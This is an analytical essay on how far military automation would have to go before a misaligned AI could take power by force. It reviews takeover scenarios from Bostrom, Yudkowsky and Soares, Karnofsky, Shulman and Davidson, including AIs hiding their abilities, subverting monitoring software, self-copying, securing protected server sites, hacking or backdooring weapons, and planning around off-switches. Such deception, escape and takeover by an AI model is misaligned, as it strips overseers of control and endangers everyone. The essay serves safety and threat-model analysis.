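# How much military automation would make an AI takeover by force possible

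## Taking power by force and the parts of a military that can be automated

After an AI takeover, AI systems rather than people hold decisive power, and people cannot take it back. Most analysts who worry about a takeover have in mind misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some picture this AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, and others as superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

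An AI takeover need not be violent, since people might gradually hand over all their decisions. Taking power by force, however, still depends on pilots, mechanics, drivers and factory workers, any of whom can refuse. Machines now do some of that work. Analysts disagree about the threshold, meaning the degree of automation at which misaligned AI could win by force.

### What the force would have to achieve

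People use "takeover" to mean seizing one government, controlling every population on Earth, or killing everyone, and these require very different amounts of force.

Seizing a single government takes the least force. Human plotters have often done it with a few battalions, though never alone. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others, because they need military personnel to use force and civil servants to carry out government action. AI could remove that dependence. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) and his guest discuss three routes: subverting the existing armed forces, building a private force that AI controls, or using elected office to dismantle checks and balances. The plotters in these scenarios are people, but a commenter on *AI-enabled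 coups* argued that they would also make things very easy for a misaligned AI, since they would have to trust it to carry out the seizure and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. Seizing one government is still not a full takeover, because other states keep their armies and people there can fight back unless the captured state can dominate them.

To control every population, an AI would have to keep forces everywhere, against people who hide, strike and sabotage. The one advantage for the AI is that it could coerce people into keeping the farms, mines and power stations running.

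Killing everyone reverses those demands. The AI would not need forces to patrol cities, and its weapon might be a pathogen rather than an army. But it would also have no human technicians to repair transformers, so it would soon stop running unless machines could already keep the power on. Extermination may therefore need fewer weapons than occupation but far more automated industry, and two analysts can name different thresholds simply because they have different outcomes in mind.

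### Five functions of a military

It helps to split military power into weapons, command, logistics, holding ground and manufacturing, because automation is moving through them at different speeds.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that each Ukrainian or Russian strike with small first-person-view (FPV) drones still takes three to six people. Each drone has its own pilot, who sees through its camera. Someone else watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. Full automation would require machines that find, choose and strike targets, and others that arm and launch those machines.

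Command means reading intelligence, deciding what matters, assigning tasks and keeping friendly aircraft out of each other's way. Software already does a good deal of this. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, lists data synthesis, threat ranking and the execution of some tasks among the things AI can now do on its own. In a fully automated command, software would issue the orders and the force would act on them without an officer's approval. Since nearly all of this work is cognitive, an AGI could in principle do it with no new hardware beyond computers and radios, and the main barrier is getting permission.

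Logistics employs many people to drive, refuel, reload, repair and evacuate the wounded. Taking crews out of vehicles removes some of this work, such as rescuing them. According to CSIS, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to recover the two crew members of an F-15E lost over Iran on 2 April 2026. In Ukraine, uncrewed vehicles already carry supplies, evacuate casualties, and lay and clear mines, but people still load and repair them. Full automation would require machines that can service other machines in the field, including ones with damage their designers didn't foresee.

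Holding ground means staying in a place and making people there obey. Soldiers staff checkpoints, search houses, guard prisoners, and decide whether a man running towards them is a threat or is looking for his child. An army can't do this work with air strikes. To automate it fully, an army would need machines that can enter buildings, detain people and keep order for years, and enough of them for the size of the population.

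Manufacturing covers the weapons and everything beneath them: chips, motors, explosives, electricity, ore. People work at every stage. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has given a name to the point at which they would no longer have to. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and thinks it plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that it will ever exist, as he explains to her in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

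### Uncrewed, automated and autonomous

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, regardless of who makes its decisions. Often a pilot a few kilometres away does. An automated system carries out a set task by itself, as an autopilot does when it holds altitude. An autonomous system has some choice in how to pursue a goal that a person gives it, and works out what to do in circumstances that nobody specified beforehand. There is no sharp line between automated and autonomous systems, and writers often confuse the two. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate even the narrower official categories.

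For weapons, at least, autonomy has an exact definition. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target here means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets or groups that an operator has selected. The classification depends on what the human does, not on how clever the machine is.

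The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to more common terms. With a human in the loop, a person selects the targets and the weapon is semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without needing further human action. The directive also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, and calls it "operator-supervised".

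US policy permits all of these. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship or base against a saturation attack. The directive requires every system to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says this means human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, not manual control of it. The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, though a defense official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive there has always been one.

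The definition may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the department had published no revision by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use.

### One drone in three versions

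Take an FPV drone with a small explosive charge, and suppose its crew wants to destroy a truck.

In the plain version, the pilot steers the drone by radio all the way into the truck, so the drone is uncrewed but hardly autonomous. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, so a one-way drone of this kind arguably falls outside it. If a jammer cuts the radio link, the drone is lost.

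Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, the software locks on, and the drone can hit the truck even if the link fails a moment later. The drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because the Department of Defense includes terminal guidance among the functions such a weapon may perform by itself, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A human is still in the loop, but may be unable to call the drone back in the last few seconds.

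In the last version, the crew sends the drone to a stretch of road with an instruction to attack military trucks. It searches, finds one and dives. This drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects the target itself. The crew has only described what to attack, and under the directive a general class of targets, or a type such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific target group. If someone is watching the video feed and can abort the attack, that person is on the loop. If the feed drops and the drone carries on, the person is in practice out of the loop.

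All three drones may come off the same production line with the same motors and differ only by a software update. That update helps a misaligned AI less than it might seem to. The pilot of the plain drone controls it only through a control station and a radio link, so an AI that had taken over the station could fly the drone even with no autonomy on board. To misuse the drone that hunts trucks, the AI would have to change the drone's target description or software before launch. An engineer still has to attach the charge to each version.

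### Why a count of drones says little

The number of drones a military uses, such as the hundreds of thousands Ukraine's forces use each month, is weak evidence of how close it is to the point where an AI could take power by force. An AI could seize very little of a force of a million drones if each had a separate pilot, while a much smaller force that takes its orders from one piece of software could be far more dangerous.

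So it matters who can direct the machines. CSIS analysts argue that the lethal decision is moving out of the drone and into the software above it, which combines sensor data, assigns targets and tracks whose drone is where. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software as well. They favor building more of it, sooner, to give the US an advantage, but their reasoning also applies to a takeover, where the command software is the obvious thing to capture. They complain that each US service and each drone maker has built its own control system, which makes things harder for commanders and would do the same for an intruder. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to put the Pentagon's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters that would begin operating by October 2027. A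 shared headquarters would make shared software more likely, but wouldn't guarantee it.

The AI inside today's weapons also differs from the kind in takeover scenarios. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) within an autonomous weapon. This suggests that a misaligned AI would have to reach the weapons from outside, through command software, communications links or the people in charge.

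The official rules for stopping the machines are better than their execution. The Department of Defense requires that its personnel be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. The White House memorandum also requires "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials on ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. A more basic worry is that the directive's list of causes of failure does not include an AI system that works against its own operators.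 The list is open-ended and runs from coding errors and jamming to enemy cyberattack, but every item on it is an accident, a mistake or the work of an enemy. Even if an off switch works well against malfunctions, it may be little use against an AI that has planned for it.

Automated weapons also have to be replaced as they are used up. An FPV drone, for example, usually flies only one attack. An AI that captured a large stock of them could do great damage for some weeks, but after that it would need a factory, the factory's suppliers, and a power grid. If people run those, they can stop work. How much this matters depends on how long the fighting lasts and on whether the AI can force or trick people into staying at their posts. Much of the disagreement over how much automation a takeover would require is about these two questions.

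Some analysts think a takeover by force would require no prior military automation, because a superintelligence could create the force it needs, or get people to supply it, even if humans still ran every army. Others think misaligned AI would need to control a large enough fraction of one automated military that the people outside that fraction could not defeat it. Still others think it would need a self-sustaining industrial base, because an AI that depends on human workers for electricity and spare parts could not keep running after winning a war against them.

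## The view that a superintelligence would need no automated military in advance

Between about 2008 and 2023, most people who described an AI takeover by force gave the world's armies a very small role. In their scenarios, the AI started as software without weapons and acquired them later, so on this view a takeover requires no military automation in advance.

### Bostrom's four phases

The best-known version of this view is in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligence that has no peers yet and wants to seize power, and he divides its rise into four phases.

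The AI starts as a "seed AI" that can improve itself a little, though its programmers still do most of the work. Eventually it becomes better at designing AI than they are. Each improvement then makes the next one easier, and the system soon becomes superintelligent. Next it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities, acting cooperative, and collecting money and computing power, legally or not. It can act in the physical world by taking control of an automated laboratory or hiring people. The last phase begins once the AI is strong enough to stop hiding.

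Bostrom thinks this phase might open with a "strike" that wipes out humanity, using a weapon that the AI designed and spread around the world during the secret phase. The weapon would be self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules). His scenario needs no army because a weapon that copies itself can start from a microscopic stock, whereas a conventional arsenal takes mines, factories and years of work.

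He lists hijacking military robots among the things an AI with superhuman hacking skill could do, and he allows that a superintelligence might take power by subverting politics, manipulating financial markets or hacking into existing weapons. These routes would not require it to invent anything, but he suspects they would be needlessly slow compared with machinery that works at molecular speed. He also names several trends that could help a future AI, including military drones and automated factories, but doubts that any of them matters: "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands." He thinks one compliant human helper would probably be enough to get it through the secret phase.

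This view depends heavily on the AI having no peers. Bostrom credits an AI with a "superpower" in technology research only if it substantially outdoes the rest of civilization combined, so an AI with that superpower could, almost by definition, out-invent any army's suppliers. It is less clear that any AI would gain such a lead, though Bostrom thinks one probably would if the climb to superintelligence were fast. If several companies' systems improved side by side, and some of them stayed loyal to people, the AI would face opponents that could also invent weapons and hunt for intruders.

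### Yudkowsky's molecular machines

Bostrom borrows his most detailed example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who sketched it in 2006 and published it in 2008. In this scenario, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, which lets it design proteins for particular jobs. It orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories and gets someone to mix what they send back, through payment, blackmail or deception. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions. The AI uses that machine to build better ones, until it can make almost anything from individual atoms, a capability called molecular manufacturing. The only human help it needs is the laboratories' routine service and a little mixing by someone who need not know the purpose.

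Yudkowsky still believes in this route, but his argument no longer depends on it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, the molecular machines arrive only at the very end of a fictional takeover by an AI called Sable. Before then, Sable escapes from its developer, earns and steals money, befriends lonely people, gains influence over biological laboratories, and arranges for a man in North Dakota to keep half a dozen advanced robots in his barn.

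At this stage Sable could kill nearly everyone, but it holds back because it still needs people to mine metals and make chips and robots. Instead it causes a pandemic whose survivors depend on it for treatment. A tenth of humanity dies within half a year, and new factories build humanoid robots to fill the empty jobs. The US military's only role is to help set up the infrastructure for the treatments quickly. Sable becomes superintelligent and builds its molecular machines about three years after leaving the lab.

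Sable depends on people far more than the AI in the older scenario, which needs a person only briefly, for one errand. Sable needs a human economy to keep running for years and to build robots. It still has no use for an automated army, but it would be in serious trouble if the miners and chipmakers stopped work.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the story's ending is a real prediction. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's website, they explain that they deliberately left molecular manufacturing out of the takeover. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop it, but they think humanity would lose even without it. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* predicts that any period in which the AI needs people to keep things running would be brief.

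### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to reach the same conclusion without assuming superintelligence. His 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs only as capable as people could win because there would be so many of them.

He takes his numbers from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing it would take to create a human-level AI and how much to run one. Training costs far more than running, so whoever trains the first such system already owns enough computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy then needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the training budget would pay for

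10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸ copies,

or about 300 million, each running for a year. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies on the same hardware, so Karnofsky expects that their number could quickly reach billions.

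The number of copies depends on the inputs, though perhaps not enough to change the conclusion. Karnofsky assumes a running cost about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training budget, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky also assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, and thinks a later date would only raise the number of copies.

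Karnofsky considers the objection that these 300 million AIs would have no bodies. He replies that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He asks readers to imagine a similar number of highly skilled people on another planet who wanted to bring down our civilization and could use only the internet to do it. He thinks we would be right to worry about them.

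People could still switch off the computers, so he describes on Cold Takes how the AIs might set up a "headquarters", a property where they can run servers, and eventually factories, without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could buy or rent it for them. The AIs might also trick a company into thinking its servers were doing ordinary work, or make a deal with a government. Once the AIs could do enough damage in return, people would hesitate to attack the headquarters, much as they hesitate to attack some small countries today.

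Karnofsky thinks that defending a piece of territory could be fairly easy for AIs if they already operated many drones and other weapons. He expects AIs to be given such jobs over time, but says the danger doesn't strictly require it. He also thinks that keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto all the computing power that nobody was using for AI.

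The argument is weakest on coordination. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs work together against people, and he sets aside the question of why they would. If they do, he thinks it would be no safer for many companies and governments to have their own AIs, because the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs relative to that of people. Yet AIs with different owners would need some way to find and trust one another, and their owners would presumably use other AIs to watch for such contact. An investigator could also pose as a recruit on any channel that one AI could use to recruit another. Without coordination, the 300 million AIs would remain a very large workforce, with only a few causing trouble.

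### Shulman's order of events

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the subject with him, described the mechanics in much more detail in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview. He begins with computer security. He reasons that an AI using robots to shoot people must already have been doing things its developers would have corrected, so their controls must have failed earlier. Those controls are all software, including the programs that train the AI, monitor it and limit what it can do online. If the AI can subvert the computers it runs on, or the ones it helps to design, its developers may keep receiving reassuring reports about a system they no longer control. Shulman thinks this may be the point at which people really lose, long before any violence begins.

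The AI can then act early or wait. If it waits, people who see no threat will build the robots themselves, and rivalry between states will push governments to automate their armed forces too. Shulman thinks AI-run industry could produce an automated military within months. The takeover might then consist of the machines disobeying their officers' orders.

An AI might act early because it expects a newer model to replace it or fears discovery. It would have few physical resources at this point, so Shulman expects it to prefer methods that depend mostly on knowledge. It could steal money and hire people, but he doubts that this would get it very far, since even tens of billions of dollars won't buy a large state's military. He takes biological weapons more seriously, which require far less equipment than nuclear ones. A government that discovered the problem could bomb the data centers, but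 it might not dare if the AI had shown that it could kill most of the population.

Shulman doesn't think such a threat would be enough to take over the world, but he thinks it could hold off attacks while the AI bargains. The AI could offer advanced technology to states that had fallen behind, in exchange for sites and workers to build server farms and robots under its control. It could also threaten individual leaders, whose movements it might know from its break-ins.

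The first armed forces on the AI's side would therefore be human. Shulman told Patel that better use of sensor data and better targeting could quickly make an ally's existing forces much more effective. He compared this to the US invasions of Iraq, where he recalled that smarter weapons helped bring the ratio of losses to around 100 to 1 in the US's favor. An AI might also find an enemy's hidden nuclear submarines so that its allies could strike them first. As the new factories produced robots, the AI would need its human allies less and less.

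Shulman puts robot forces late in his scenario because each robot has to be built. Better software can run on every existing chip at once, but robots, like chips with an improved design, help only as factories make them. He also says he deliberately avoids nanotechnology and other inventions whose feasibility people doubt. If they work, he thinks a takeover would be much easier than the one he describes.

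He thinks the earliest stage is the most dangerous for the AI because large server farms are easy to find, which is one reason he expects it to start in secret. Unlike any human conspiracy, the AI also has to produce work that looks good to people while they still control its training, including plans for stopping an AI rebellion. In 2023 he estimated the chance of a forcible takeover at about one in four or one in five.

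### Inventing the weapons

Bostrom's strike and Yudkowsky's original scenario both require the AI to invent, probably within weeks or months, a physical technology that nobody has. Thinking alone wouldn't be enough, because new machinery fails for reasons its designers didn't foresee, and someone has to build it, find out what went wrong and try again. The technology may also be impossible. An older Open Philanthropy review of atomically precise manufacturing found little consensus on whether it was feasible.

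If the work took ten years in laboratories full of people, the AI would have to avoid being caught for that long or be able to defend itself if it was caught. Existing armies would then matter again, both as a danger to the AI and as something for it to capture.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such machines already exist in nature. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves, some within hours. They also argue that experiments with molecules can be quick, and that a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a human would plan them well and learn much more from each result. Yudkowsky adds that critics told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence might not be able to predict how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is far from superintelligent, has since done so for nearly all natural proteins.

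Yudkowsky was right about protein folding, and his critics should probably be less confident now. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and there is no comparable collection of working molecular factories for an AI to study. Algae show that such machines can exist, but we can't infer from them how long it would take to design one. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence could learn to write its own DNA in less than a week, and I see no reason to treat this estimate as more than that.

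Their other reply is that the argument holds without any such technology, because a superintelligence would win with lesser means. A Lawfare review of the book lists this among the questions they leave open. Without the new technology, the AI would need help from many more people.

### Finding the helpers

Getting people to do tasks for an AI looks easy. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X that asked for money to rent its own server. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its cryptocurrency holdings later reached about $51 million on paper. An AI with that much money could hire many people who didn't know what they were working on.

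A takeover without new technology needs much more help than one with it, including factories, territory and armed protection. Thousands of people would have to take part, and any of them could become suspicious, talk or quit. Governments also have an obvious reason to refuse. Patel told Shulman that he found it hard to imagine a government stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army.

Shulman replied that a government might agree because it feared that a rival would accept the offer first. The AI could promise good treatment afterwards, threaten leaders who refused, and negotiate better than any human politician. He also pointed to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people with grievances against it. The Spaniards later subjugated these allies too.

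The comparison supports Shulman on one point, since people do sometimes help a dangerous newcomer against a neighbor they hate. But the Spaniards arrived with their own soldiers and weapons. An AI still looking for allies has only servers, which its hosts can unplug unless it can already threaten them with something terrible. In Shulman's account that threat is a pathogen, so the bargaining also depends on the AI's ability to develop a weapon, though a less exotic one than Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's.

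Unwitting human help is more plausible. A state that automates its army because it fears its rivals doesn't need an AI to persuade it, and if the AI has already subverted the software, every new machine makes the AI stronger. Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* treats robots as a requirement. Shulman doesn't go that far, but in the version of his scenario that is easiest for the AI, people have automated the military before the takeover begins.

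## The view that control of part of an automated military is enough

If people automate their armed forces first, a misaligned AI may not need to control all of them to take over. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest argument for this in *AI-enabled coups*, which the AI strategy institute Forethought published in April 2025. The paper is about coups plotted by people, so some of its argument doesn't apply to an AI that acts for itself.

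### Why a fraction might be enough

Coup plotters need soldiers' help, and in mature democracies they almost never get it, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that replaced those soldiers would have no such loyalty unless someone built it in.

The argument so far shows only that a fully automated army would be dangerous. Davidson and his co-authors use past coups to argue that controlling part of one would be enough to seize power. They cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which took very few troops. Sixty soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other forces stay out of such coups because they fear bloodshed, can't tell what is happening until too late, or believe that the coup has support.

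Davidson describes the mechanism in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues, and they want to be on the winning side, so each unit does what it expects the others to do. An army may therefore defend a government that most of its members dislike. Plotters try to change everyone's expectations at once. They capture the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on the lack of public objection to make the claim believable. Units that prefer the old government may never learn that they are the majority.

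In an automated army, the bystanders could be AI systems. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of the systems being secretly loyal to the plotter would be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The 10% is an illustration, and he and his co-authors don't estimate how much of a military would have to be automated. They worry most about the wide deployment of AI that can run robots and drones in place of soldiers. In April 2025 they judged that existing systems were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for a coup by hacking. That judgement probably holds today, since each FPV drone strike in Ukraine still takes three to six people.

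### Turkey's 1.5 percent

The failed coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016 is a useful test because the army published figures. According to the news site Bianet, the General Staff counted 8,651 participants, and the armed forces had 570,111 personnel that month:

8,651 ÷ 570,111 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%.

The plotters in Turkey's coup attempt were well armed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey’s coup attempt* lists 74 tanks, 37 helicopters and 35 planes, 24 of them fighter jets. The Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Facts on the July 15th Coup Attempt* says the coup failed because the chain of command and most of the armed forces opposed it from the beginning, while police resisted and crowds stood in front of the tanks. This is the winning side's account, but the numbers fit it. About 65 members of the armed forces stayed out of the coup for each one who took part,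 so if only a tenth of them had been ready to fight, they would have outnumbered the plotters by more than six to one.

Park Chung Hee took power in South Korea in 1961 with a smaller share of the army, a few thousand of roughly 600,000 men. The army's chief of staff nominally led the plotters' committee, which must have made it hard for other units to tell whom to defend. In both countries, the size of the rebel force mattered less than what everyone else did.

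The same is true of an automated force. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 10% of one. If the other 90% does nothing, the AI wins. If a quarter of that 90% fights back, the AI faces 22.5% of the force and is outnumbered by more than two to one, so it would need much better tactics or some way to disable its opponents. The threshold therefore depends on both the share the AI controls and the share that would resist it. Machines may do better than soldiers with the same weapons, because they need not hesitate to drive a tank at a crowd, as a human crew might.

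### Five routes and the automation each requires

*AI-enabled coups* covers five ways AI could help someone take a state by force, and only three of them require an automated military.

One of those three is a flawed command structure, in which the machines obey a single person. Davidson thinks a US president could bring this about openly, by insisting that military robots follow the commander-in-chief just as drones have always followed instructions. He isn't confident that the Constitution, read line by line, would forbid it. A misaligned AI can't use this route directly, since a person gives the orders, but it could benefit from a person's coup. Davidson told AXRP that if a president believed the robots were loyal but they were misaligned, the coup would lay the groundwork for an AI takeover. The AI would only have to obey until the president had removed everyone who could stop it.

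Another is hidden loyalty. A company's chief executive could order AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the military's systems. Several arms makers might all use the leading company's AI to design their weapons, which would give that company influence over equipment it never sold. This is the closest match to misaligned AI, because hiding a goal from inspectors is much the same task whether the goal belongs to an executive or to the AI. But Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible earlier than unprompted deception. An executive could use a million capable AIs to work out how to train a model to pass the inspectors' tests, whereas a misaligned model would have to work out for itself how to pass tests it had never seen.

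Davidson also doubts that anyone could easily spread a hidden loyalty through a whole arsenal. He expects hundreds of specialized AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, with people or other AIs at the contractors checking the designs. An AI that wanted to control all of it would have to hide loyalties in many different systems and get them past many reviewers. He thinks this might be impossible, and it would be as much of an obstacle for a misaligned AI as for an executive.

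The last route that requires widespread military automation is to hack the machines after the armed forces have deployed them. An attacker could take over some and disable others, adding to its own force and reducing the resistance. Davidson and his co-authors think this could work on a large scale if one company's AI had designed most of the systems in a hurry and reused the same software, because a few weaknesses might then affect most of them. A misaligned AI could use this route without a human plotter if it were much better at hacking than the defenders and their AIs.

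A private group that could quickly build its own force would not need the existing military to be automated. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a company has replaced its employees with AI and built a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones, and there are no human workers to report it. The drones neutralize key officials and then patrol the capital. This route relies on industrial automation instead of military automation, and probably requires more automation overall.

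The remaining route requires the least hardware. The army still consists of people, but most of its officers take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few conspirators hack the system and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A captured radio station serves the same purpose in a traditional coup, but here each officer hears the news from an adviser he trusts. A misaligned AI could send the same message without being hacked. But the soldiers would still have the weapons and would obey whichever general or politician they believed had won, so the AI would need that person to keep doing what it wanted.

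### How an AI differs from a human plotter

An AI has some advantages over a general. It doesn't have to recruit officers who might reveal the plan, and copies of it in different weapons could act at the same moment without meeting to plan it. It can also wait for years without aging or losing its command.

The AI's great disadvantage is that people have little reason to join it. Singh's account depends on soldiers wanting to be on the winning side, which makes sense when the winner is another general who will still need an army. Soldiers who learned that an AI had seized the capital might fight even if they expected to lose. The AI would therefore probably use a human figurehead, perhaps one who believed he was in charge. It would have to keep its role secret as long as it depended on people's obedience.

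A junta also needs the rest of the country to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. He told AXRP that sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace the people who refused to cooperate. An AI that controlled only part of an army would not yet have those replacements, so it would face the same problem as the military government in Ghana.

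Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his estimate for an AI takeover, and calls the number "very made up". He reaches it partly by assuming that two of the necessary steps each have about a 40% chance. The estimate depends on people's ambitions and institutions as well as on weapons, so it is weak evidence of how much automation a misaligned AI would need.

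### Shulman on armies and police

Carl Shulman made a related argument a year earlier, in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast. He said democracies survive because rival factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them, and because armies stay out of politics. AI could suddenly replace many of the people who would refuse to go along with a coup. Once AI systems serve as soldiers and police, constitutional government depends on what those systems are disposed to do.

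A takeover would be easier if the same AI ran both the army and the police, because a plotter who captured it would face no second armed force inside the country. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the police were among the forces that resisted the rebel soldiers, and 62 officers died.

Shulman explained that people seldom discuss this because it doesn't apply to existing systems. AI makes today's forces somewhat more effective, but there are no automated tanks and planes maintained by robots. Including maintenance makes this test stricter than the one in *AI-enabled coups*, and the difference may be due to the length of time being considered. Machines that people had fuelled and repaired the day before might be enough for a coup, which can be over in a night, but a force that has to control a country for years needs continued maintenance.

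He expects armies to pass his test eventually unless states agree not to let them. If there were thousands of robots for every person, he said, giving up military AI would be close to disarmament, and any ban would need a way to stop states that broke it. He also warned that the US military might one day buy AI that would start obeying its supplier when given a code word. An aircraft maker such as Boeing, he says in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, would have much less to gain from sabotaging its products than an AI supplier would.

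Shulman proposes building machines that reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. This makes sense as a safeguard against a president who wants to overthrow the legislature, but it could make matters worse if the AI is misaligned, because people would find it very hard to regain control of a force that can refuse its commanders and resist reprogramming. Shulman says that the problems of AI alignment and honest AI advice would also have to be solved.

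Davidson and his co-authors suggest several safeguards that rely less on the machines' good judgement. Large forces could take orders only through many human officers, and each weapon could have a simple off-switch that people control from a distance. They also want several suppliers, so that no single one could subvert enough machines for a coup. But if 10% of a force can win while the other 90% stands by, having ten suppliers helps only if the other nine suppliers' machines intervene or people switch off the rebelling machines in time. And if all ten had used the same AI to design their products, they would protect no better than one supplier. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI control each robot and another company's AI be able to shut it down. That would help as long as a misaligned AI could not subvert both, but whoever gained control of the shutdown system could also use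 it to turn off the loyal machines.

### From one capital to the world

Foreign armies can reverse a coup that has succeeded at home. *AI-enabled coups* lists the overthrow of President Léon M'ba of Gabon by 150 soldiers in February 1964 as a successful coup, but French troops put M'ba back in office within about two days. In the Republic of the Congo in 1966, more than 200 Cuban soldiers protected the government and its radio station against mutinous paratroopers, and the coup failed. Foreign troops have their own commanders, so they have much less reason to care which side the local officers think is winning.

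No foreign state could rescue the US government so easily. But an AI that controlled part of the US military would still face Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons, and rivals might be willing to bomb its data centers if they knew what had happened. It could try to deter them with the captured American arsenal, but the human crews of missile submarines and silos might refuse to help, and it would then need new weapons of its own. Human units elsewhere in the country would also still be armed, and some might side with the foreign states.

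Secrecy would help the AI here too. If a president appeared to have taken power for himself, other governments would probably treat it as an internal matter and maintain relations with him, as they have with many dictators. That would give the AI time to prepare.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that a coup in the leading country could eventually extend to the whole world, because very rapid AI progress could make that country dominant over all the others. That country might stop other states from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that change the strategic balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, or grow faster than everyone else. Davidson told AXRP that he doubts the United States would use such a lead to dominate everyone if power inside it remained divided, because many Americans value trade and allies, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad. A dictator, or an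 AI that controlled the dictator, could overrule these people and companies.

This answer holds only if the captured state has a large lead in AI. A rival with AI of similar quality, or only a few months behind, could develop the same weapons or attack before the captured state became too strong. The automated part of the army also helps less at this stage than it did in the capital. Research and industry would have to produce the means to defeat the other great powers, and unless machines already did that work, the AI would depend for months or years on people who could go on strike.

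## The view that AI must first be able to run industry without people

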